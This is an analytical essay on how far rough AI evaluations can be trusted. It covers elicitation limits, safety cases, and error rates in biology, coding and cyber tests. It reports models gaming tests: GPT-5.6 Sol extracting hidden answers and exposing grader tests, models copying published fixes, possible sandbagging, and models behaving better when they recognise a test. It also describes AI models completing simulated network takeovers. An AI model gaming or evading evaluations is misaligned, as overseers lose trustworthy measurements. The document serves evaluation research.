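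Cohen and colleagues also suggest why rushed officials approve drugs instead of rejecting them. The number of approvals is visible immediately, while harm may take years to appear, and both companies and patient groups lobby for approval. An AI company has similar reasons to release a model and more freedom to do so because it judges its own product, whereas the FDA is independent of drug makers and keeps a drug off the market until it has decided. The pressure to release is therefore probably stronger at an AI company, though no comparable study has measured it.

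Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators could send some of the drugs they approve in busy periods for a second review before giving the final go-ahead. An AI company could similarly have fresh staff review any rough result that it interpreted in the last days before a launch. This would take little work compared with a new evaluation, but it would help only if the company were willing to delay the launch.

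### Antibody tests that the FDA let companies sell without review

An antibody test checks blood for signs of a past infection. On 16 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA let companies sell such tests without its authorisation while its staff concentrated on tests for current infection. Companies had to validate their own tests and state that the FDA had not reviewed them, according to CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021).

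Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell antibody tests, and by the end of April 164 had, Fierce Biotech reported. Some of the tests performed poorly. MedTech Dive reported that false claims and falsified data were more common than among tests for current infection, which companies could not sell on the same terms. The FDA sent a letter about antibody tests on 17 April and reversed the policy on 4 May, seven weeks after introducing it.

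Commercial manufacturers now had to apply for authorisation, and the FDA recommended minimum levels of performance. O'Reilly's *What you should know on FDA’s new SARS-CoV-2 antibody test rules* explains that laboratories could still offer tests they had developed themselves without applying. By 1 February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 tests from its listings, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 companies on an import alert, according to Medical Device Network. Quartz describes the 225 removals as withdrawn authorisations, which is less plausible because the March policy had let companies sell tests that the FDA had never authorised.

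#### How accurate the tests were

No reliable figure exists for the accuracy of all the tests on sale in those weeks, because officials had only the manufacturer's word for most of them. In *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, which explains the agency's reversal, Shah and Shuren mention that the National Cancer Institute had shared validation data on 13 test kits. Even if each kit came from a different manufacturer, that covers only 8% of the 164 manufacturers. Researchers at Oxford judged that the antibody tests then available were not accurate enough for mass screening, according to Fierce Biotech.

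Antibody tests needed to be very accurate because few people had yet had the virus. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 have been infected, and that a test correctly identifies 90% of them and 95% of everyone else. The test gives 45 correct positives and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the positive results are wrong. If the test correctly clears only 85% of the uninfected, there are about 143 false positives and three in four positive results are wrong. A company with few dangerous models would face the same problem with false alarms.

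A false positive was also the more dangerous mistake, because it could lead people to believe they were protected. In AI evaluations, this is called false reassurance. Demand for the tests increased the danger. *Antibody (serology) tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) describes how political leaders promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy before they existed. Many people wanted a test so they could avoid restrictions.

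#### How the FDA later explained its decision

In May 2020 Shah and Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's medical devices centre, presented the change as part of a careful balancing of risks and benefits. Nine months later Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, who was responsible for diagnostic tests, wrote in *The FDA's Experience with Covid-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) that the March policy had been "flawed". They accepted that other factors, including officials who promoted poor tests, may have encouraged companies to sell them, but said that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen."

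The two officials concluded that the FDA should authorise tests before companies sell them, even in an emergency. Their other main recommendation was that the government, or someone acting for it, should evaluate tests, with the arrangements in place before an outbreak. RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, reported that the National Cancer Institute's work from early May was the first time the federal government had evaluated such tests itself to inform authorisations. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* reprints passages in which the officials also call for better ways of generating evidence and sharing it between countries.

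Some evidence supports their distrust of companies' own checks. Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021) describes Covid-19 tests with faults in their design or validation that developers had to fix before the FDA would authorise them. Pew was arguing for a law to strengthen the agency's powers, so it had reason to emphasise such cases. Even so, the cases show that reviewers found problems in tests that the developers had considered ready.

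#### What applies to AI evaluations

The antibody case resembles the worked example with holding as the default. Without a test, most people would have kept taking precautions, and a false positive gave them a reason to stop. Bad tests could therefore have been worse than no tests, as the questions with an unsuspected sensitivity of 40% were. But the FDA's figures cover only manufacturers, letters and removals, so they show that the policy let in many poor tests, not how many people caught or spread the virus because of a wrong result.

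The March policy also relied on honest labelling. Companies could sell a test that nobody had checked as long as they said so, but the warning did not prevent confusion. This is a bad sign for AI rules that depend mainly on disclosure. There may be less confusion with AI evaluations, because a regulator or a company's safety lead will probably read the caveats in a report more carefully than a worried patient reads a label. But journalists and customers who see only the headline score are in much the same position as the patient.

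AI regulators could not easily copy the FDA's reversal. A laboratory can check an antibody kit within weeks by using it on blood samples from people whose infection history it knows. Nobody has an equivalent collection of AI models with known levels of danger, and the earlier estimate for validating a test against twenty models was 13 to 18 months. If officials required validated tests for AI tomorrow, developers would have to stop releasing models or ignore the rule.

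Shuren and Stenzel's advice to prepare in advance is easier to apply, because a government institute could run uplift trials on older models before a company's next release date.

In the spring of 2020, scientists were unsure whether people who had recovered from Covid-19 were immune, so even a perfectly accurate antibody kit could not have shown buyers whether they were safe. Similarly, without uplift trials, the chatbot company can't learn from its 100 questions whether the chatbot would help people cause harm.

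## Matching the claim to what a rough test can show

Even without an uplift trial, the company can conclude from the score of 52 that its chatbot can answer at least 52 of the questions, unless it guessed well or saw them in training. The company can't conclude that the chatbot could never answer more. Many bad decisions based on rough tests start with someone treating a low score as proof that a model can't do something.

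### Why a failure proves less than a success

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that current evaluations can establish a *lower bound* on a model's ability but not an *upper bound*, a level the model cannot exceed. If a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much. But like Apollo Research, Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell how thorough the elicitation was, so a later team could get the model to succeed at a task it had failed.

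Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw, in a 2024 benchmark. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the model a better *scaffold*, the software that surrounds a model and supplies it with tools. With the new scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

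This example shows how badly a test with little elicitation can mislead, but not that a team would be as far off after months of elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart could reply that nobody can tell how close a given team has come to the model's limit. They also point out that scores on several other benchmarks have risen steadily as people improved the tools used with an unchanged model.

Lower bounds have limits too. If a model correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, testers can predict a similar score on other questions of that kind, but not necessarily similar success in real attacks, which involve different tasks. A model can also appear to succeed by cheating, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

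#### The premises behind "it cannot"

Companies often have to argue that a model lacks an ability, and this is called an *inability argument*. It usually forms part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe. The chatbot company's version would go like this:

1. Nobody could use the chatbot to guide a novice through the procedure unless it could answer at least 60 of the questions (the prerequisite premise).
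2. If it could answer 60, the testers would have got it to do so (the elicitation premise).
3. The testers got it to answer only 52.
4. Therefore nobody can use the chatbot to guide a novice through the procedure.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists both premises among the assumptions developers should have to justify. The GPT-4 Turbo example is evidence against only the elicitation premise. The prerequisite premise could be false no matter how hard the testers try, as it would be for the chatbot that watches through a phone camera.

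A company can rule out a danger if its model fails a test that every model capable of the real task would pass, so an easy test suits this purpose. To prove the danger, it needs a realistic test that only a model capable of the real task would pass. Nobody has shown that the 100 questions are good for either purpose.

How much the elicitation premise requires depends on the risk. For misuse, testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. Barnett and Thiergart think a company might be able to justify this claim if its testers can use fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) and versions without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. The testers lose this advantage if somebody steals the model or the company publishes its weights (the numbers that make the model work). A government with skilled staff might match the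 testers anyway. Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or draw out too little of a model's ability.

Testers would need to find the true limit of a model's abilities if it might act against its developers' wishes, because it might use an ability that no human had drawn out or deliberately do badly on the test. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to justify the elicitation premise for such models, so their claim that tests give no upper bounds is strongest for autonomous models. For misuse, a good team could still establish a temporary upper bound on what a particular group of attackers could achieve.

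#### Three replies

Defenders of inability arguments can choose a test much easier than the dangerous task, so that a model that fails it is well short of being able to do the task. For example, a chatbot that can't name the equipment for a laboratory procedure probably can't talk a novice through it. This approach works well for weak models, but the most advanced models now pass most of the easy tests.

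Testers can also fine-tune the model on the task itself, which may overcome deliberate underperformance. If the model still fails, they have much better evidence that it lacks the ability. The chatbot company could do this because biologists already know the right answers to its questions. But fine-tuning requires examples, so testers can't use it to check whether a model could discover a type of attack that no human has thought of.

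Testers can also compare a new model with an earlier one, and the comparison is still fair if they underestimate both models' abilities to the same degree. METR made this kind of comparison when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. It had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves, and it judged the new model to be a low-risk improvement of that kind.

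However, the errors may differ between models, and the earlier model may have been less safe than people thought. Small increases can also add up. If a company accepted any model that scored no more than five points above the last one, it could move from 40 to 60 on the 100 questions in four releases without recording a worrying change. The Code of Practice reduces this problem by requiring that a new model under its "similarly safe" exception score no higher than the reference model.

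Barnett and Thiergart argue convincingly that a model's failure on a test doesn't guarantee that it is safe, but a company rarely needs a guarantee. A model that fails after serious elicitation is still less likely to be dangerous. How much less likely depends on the test's sensitivity, as in the worked example. Barnett and Thiergart also say that developers should probably run evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions behind them.

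### Ten attempts to take over a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, in which the attacker starts with access and has to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

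The three successes in ten attempts prove that the model can carry out this attack alone, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. That interval applies only to this network, because all ten attempts were on it. A claim about company networks in general would rest on a sample of one network.

The real rate could also be higher, because the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per attempt. But the network was easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no active defenders or defensive software and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI kept its conclusion close to this evidence. It said that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but that AISI couldn't say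 for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

#### What ten failures would have left open

Now suppose the model had failed all ten times. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

So ten failures would have been consistent with a model that succeeds about one time in four. A model with a 5% success rate would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time, yet a criminal who ran it 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders, which could make it harder to complete 50 runs.

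More attempts would lower the limit slowly. AISI would need 59 attempts without a success to bring it below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that is about 6 billion and 30 billion tokens. These limits would still depend on the tools, token budget and model version.

Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network, which represents industrial control equipment. AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come before the industrial ones. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who had taken the first result as an upper bound would have been wrong within weeks, even though Anthropic had not announced a new model.

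The newer version also completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, but ten attempts are too few to confirm an improvement. If the two versions were equally good, a split of the nine successes at least this uneven would happen by chance about 37% of the time. Completing Cooling Tower is much clearer evidence of a change.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*. It gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take skilled people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then records how often the model completes each one. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the model itself takes.

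METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. METR's estimates varied widely depending on which of three methods it used to count these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
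|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR also said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so two of the three estimates are above the range that the suite can measure reliably.

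A decision-maker can still use the lower ends of the intervals. Suppose a rule requires extra security for any model with a time horizon above four hours. GPT-5.6 Sol meets that condition under all three methods, so an official can apply the rule without deciding how to treat cheating. If the threshold is 24 hours, the official can't tell from the data whether the rule applies, because the standard estimate is below 24 hours, its interval extends above it, and the other two estimates are far above it. Legislators who want to use rough measurements would therefore do well to set thresholds far below the point where a test stops working.

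The official should also ask how the number will be used. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants honest work. But for someone worried about hacking, a model that breaks into the marking system has demonstrated a relevant skill, whatever its score. METR's records of cheating show that the model will exploit weaknesses in its environment at least some of the time, and that finding doesn't depend on any time-horizon estimate.

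METR did assess the risk, and believed that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research because it was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI ability. The judgment depends on progress being steady and on OpenAI's figures being right. OpenAI also had to approve the publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

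AISI's own set of shorter cybersecurity tasks has a similar ceiling. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Such a test is *saturated*, meaning the best models do too well for it to measure how good they are.

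### What developers rely on when their tests are saturated

For several years, Anthropic used a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests for one of its main concerns, that a model could greatly speed up AI research. The tasks covered abilities a model would probably need to do this, so failing them was evidence that it couldn't. A model that passes can no longer be ruled out this way, but passing doesn't show that it is dangerous, because speeding up AI research may require much more than the tasks test.

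By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had beaten Anthropic's top human thresholds on all these tasks. Anthropic wrote in its system card that the tests no longer provided evidence that the model fell short of the danger level. In July, Anthropic still published the results for Claude Opus 5, but said they were no longer a ["loadbearing" part of its decision]. Anthropic did not run the tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September.

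Anthropic now relies most on its staff's experience. In each of these three system cards, it said the main reason for its decision was that employees had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. People who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that no test covers. But they are judging their own employer's product, and Anthropic admitted that making the basis for this judgement clear to others is "inherently difficult".

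#### Staff surveys

Surveys capture some of that experience. Anthropic included an "internal model use survey" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In February 2026, it asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five did not initially choose the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question.

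METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey could not support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which meant any probability below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have chosen that answer. METR also objected to the survey's wording, which stated that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the danger in or out. It doubted that people can judge accurately how much AI helps them, and noted that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result towards low risk.

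METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests supported it and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That public record is strong evidence, but a company can't have it before release.

The next survey, on Mythos Preview, had 18 participants. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants, but it did not do so this time.

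Anthropic also asks its staff how much more productive they feel. For Opus 4.6, estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, according to The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), a newsletter quoting the system card. For Mythos Preview, the average was about four times normal productivity. Anthropic argued that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, partly because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned what the fourfold figure meant, and METR later suspected that it was too high, according to Anthropic's September system card. If it was, it made the model look more dangerous than it was.

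#### Trend comparisons

Anthropic also tracks whether its models are improving faster than before. It uses its own version of Epoch AI's index, built on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and divides the recent rate of improvement by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, the result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the timeline. The company was looking for a doubling in the pace of progress, caused by AI itself. The index showed that progress had sped up but not why, so Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and concluded that human research explained the gains. It called this its most direct evidence and the evidence it was least able to publish.

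By September, with later models to compare, Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview had probably been a one-time step up, after which progress continued at the old pace. That supports its April decision, but the evidence took five months to emerge. A trend comparison is therefore weakest for the newest model, which is the one the company has to decide about.

The index is also imprecise. Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1 (interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 at 161.3 (interval 157.3 to 165.4), and reasonably called them indistinguishable. But the case for Mythos 5 had rested mainly on staff experience, so Opus 5's similarity to it adds little independent evidence.

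#### New tests and outside checks

Anthropic has built a harder test, CoBench, which gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to diagnose problems that engineers later solved. An AI model grades the answers. Anthropic estimates that a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, so Anthropic again has a test that a model can fail.

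METR also had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1. It found that the model performed below expert level on the tasks that needed the most judgement, and concluded that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. METR drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, so its conclusion is only partly independent.

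### The strongest sentence each result supports

A safety lead could use the sentences below to limit what a release report claims. They apply only if testers have checked for cheating and for questions the model saw in training.

| Rough result | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| The chatbot answers 52 of 100 questions | "With these prompts and tools, the chatbot answered 52 of these questions." |
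| The model completes a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts | "The model can carry out this attack on this network, and succeeds in roughly 7% to 65% of attempts under these conditions." |
| The model fails in all 10 attempts | "With these tools and this budget, the model probably succeeds at this task less than 26% of the time." |
| The model fails an easy prerequisite task, even after fine-tuning | "Attackers with less skill and access than our testers probably can't use this model for the dangerous task yet." |
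| The time horizon is 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on the scoring | "The time horizon is probably at least five hours, and we can't give a maximum." |
| The model passes nearly every task in the suite | "The model can do tasks as hard as these, and we don't know how much more it can do." |
| The model scores about the same as an earlier one | "The model is probably about as dangerous as the earlier one, however dangerous that is." |
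| Most of 18 employees doubt that the model could replace a junior colleague | "Most of the staff we asked have not seen the model do a junior colleague's job." |

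## Spotting a rough result that misleads

A carefully worded claim is still wrong if the result behind it is wrong. Researchers have checked a few rough results in biology, software and tests of model behaviour against better evidence. In biology and software, the scores mostly made AI look more useful than it turned out to be. But tests of behaviour probably make models look better behaved than they are, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. A safety team can check for most of these problems in about a week, using these cases as a guide.

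### Expert scores and novices in a laboratory

By mid-2025, leading models were beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, so people feared that the models could guide novices through dangerous work. Hong and colleagues tested this in a trial where 153 novices attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The novices had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The AI group used models without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

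The researchers chose in advance to measure mainly how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

The AI group did better on smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. The researchers added this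 analysis because so few people had finished the core tasks, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

#### Why the trial neither confirms nor refutes the tests

The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

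Because participants used a mixture of models, the results also can't show whether a model with a higher written score helps novices more. A regulator needs to know that before using the scores to decide which models are dangerous.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the test scores and the laboratory results. The first is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, for example. If this is the main reason, the written tests overstate the danger from novices but could still be accurate for trained biologists. The second is that participants used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. If so, the trial would understate what a more practised novice could do. However, heavier users did no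 better at growing cells, which is some evidence against this explanation.

The trial can still inform some decisions. If officials would act only on a threefold increase in novices' success, the estimate suggests that mid-2025 models fell short of that on a typical task. If they would act on a 1.5-fold increase, they can't use the trial to decide whether to act.

### Coding tests with faulty marking

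SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software projects and checks its solutions with automated tests hidden from the model. OpenAI chose the 500 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the chosen problems were flawed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole set even if the other 362 were all sound. The most common flaw was a test that required details the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Other tests checked for extra work that the description left out.

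These flaws made scores too low. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so someone who saw just the scores could have concluded that AI coding ability was levelling off, when models were nearing the highest score the test fairly allowed.

Exposure to the problems during training pushed scores in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, worth about six percentage points. In one, its written reasoning included details from the software's release notes that it needed to solve it. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. The two errors partly cancel out, and a single score doesn't show how large either one is. OpenAI also had some incentive to retire a benchmark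 that Anthropic's models had led for most of its history, although it used its own model as the main example of contamination.

#### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 of the test's 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while software engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The best models' pass rate on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months.

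A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers judged only 482 of the benchmark's tasks to be sound. At least 105 of the passes must therefore have come on tasks they considered broken. The engineers found that some of the broken tasks, 9.4% of the benchmark, had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass.

Models were also copying answers. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had an AI model classify 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Opus 4.8 had looked up the published fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked the web and the project's later history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, so it gains when public ones look unreliable, but its own model did worst in the study, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI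 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding copied solutions.

#### Whether a passing solution is good enough to use

Even on a sound problem, a solution can pass the automated tests and still be something nobody would want. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution.

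METR also gave the maintainers 47 human solutions that their projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgements vary. After adjusting for this variation, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that had passed the automated tests. On average, the automated score was 24 percentage points higher than the share of solutions the maintainers would accept. Some rejected solutions were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

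The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise after a review. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work.

### Developers who thought AI made them faster

Tests on isolated problems don't show whether AI speeds up people's normal work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that measured this directly. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use.

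Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside economists had predicted a 39% saving and outside machine learning experts 38%. At the time, the best models could solve between 40% and 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own.

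The developers were skilled and worked on large, familiar projects with high standards, and Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that AI is unhelpful elsewhere. But the developers' mistake about their own speed matters for companies that rely on staff surveys, as Anthropic does when it judges whether its models could speed up AI research. The developers were describing work they had just done, and on average they were still wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

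METR tried to update the result with a study that began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others. METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than the first trial found, but it calls the new data only very weak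 evidence of how much more.

The first trial was good evidence about AI tools in early 2025, but an official who quoted its 19% slowdown today would mislead people. Careful trials can become harder to run as AI improves, and METR is now looking for other ways to measure the tools' effect.

### Models that recognise a test

Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models can distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use better than chance. This matters most for tests of behaviour, which check whether a model deceives people or breaks rules when it has the opportunity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that editing a model's reasoning about being tested, or adjusting the related internal activity, changed how safely the model behaved. Some of the good behaviour in such tests may therefore depend on the model recognising the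 test.

Companies' system cards now report how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. These rates are a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because it can do so without writing anything about it. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 2% of the runs it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. In 1,000 test runs, it recognises 500 as tests but mentions this in only 100. The testers see ten violations, a rate of 1%. If they discard the 100 runs in which the model mentioned a test, the rate rises to 1.1%, still only about half the true figure.

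Researchers hope that examining a model's internal activity will reveal when it recognises a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tests this on a model trained not to mention tests in its reasoning but to put a marker in its answer when it recognises one. Researchers could then check detection methods against the marker. Current methods proved unreliable even in this simplified setting, so they can't be relied on to rule out unspoken test recognition in a real model.

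*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. The evaluator appears to be Apollo Research, and the model Claude Opus 4.6. Declining avoided false reassurance, but where models are released by default, it had no more effect than running no test.

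In coding tests, awareness can raise a score. Jain describes a model that was working on a bug reported in 2019 when it found that the software it had been given already worked correctly. It inferred that someone had solved the problem and looked for the published answer. Awareness could therefore make a model look safer in one test and more capable in another.

### Rough results that held up

A closer check confirmed some rough results. When Jain reran two benchmarks with the web and later project history blocked, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point on each, so its original scores were about right. Jain also compared 18 combinations of model and setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test. Claude Opus 4.8 on its highest setting came first with and without these restrictions, while Cursor's own model dropped from ninth to last under them. A team that used the unrestricted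 results only to choose the strongest model would have chosen correctly.

METR had maintainers review 31 solutions, covering 27 problems, that had failed the automated tests. The maintainers mostly agreed with the tests, finding a valid solution for only one of the problems (3.7%). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. The maintainers may also have rejected some solutions for poor style that OpenAI's engineers would have counted as correct.

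Anthropic's April 2026 judgement about Claude Mythos Preview, based partly on trend comparisons, has also held up so far.

The failures of rough evaluations probably get more attention than their successes. Researchers have more reason to audit a test when its scores look suspicious, and an audit that finds no problems is less interesting to publish. When a pre-release test finds a flaw and the company fixes it, nobody learns how much harm the flaw would have caused, so such successes are hard to count.

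### What the cases say about error rates

The table shows which way each rough result erred and what that error would lead to if an official used a similar result to identify dangerous models.

| Rough result | Better evidence | Error | Likely consequence in a test for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models beat experts on written biology tests | Novices in Hong and colleagues' trial | May overstate the help to novices | Perhaps false alarms |
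| SWE-bench Verified scores | OpenAI's audit | Too low because of faulty tests, too high because of training exposure | Either error |
| Solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified | METR's maintainers | 24 points too high as a measure of acceptable solutions | False alarms |
| SWE-Bench Pro scores | Jain's runs with the web and later project history blocked | From under 1 to about 21 points too high, depending on the model | False alarms |
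| Developers' belief that AI saved 20% of their time | METR's first trial | Too high, since AI added 19% | False alarms |
| Good behaviour in tests | Experiments that alter a model's awareness of tests | Probably too good | False reassurance |

Most of the measured errors make false alarms more likely. If typical, this would be fairly good news, because a missed danger was 20 times as bad as a needless delay in the chatbot company's worked example. But the pattern may come from the cases that researchers choose to study. Suspiciously high scores attract auditors, whereas a missed danger is discovered only when somebody gets the model to show the ability, as Project Naptime did with GPT-4 Turbo.

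We can't calculate sensitivity from any of these cases, because none of the studies established that a model was dangerous. Hong and colleagues came closest to measuring danger itself, but we can't tell from their trial whether mid-2025 models gave novices meaningful help.

METR's study of maintainers produces an error rate because someone judged each solution a second time. But that rate is for marking individual pieces of code, and one mistake in 27 problems is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 19%. Small samples would also limit a test for dangerous models. If the test flagged all of the first ten dangerous models, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%.

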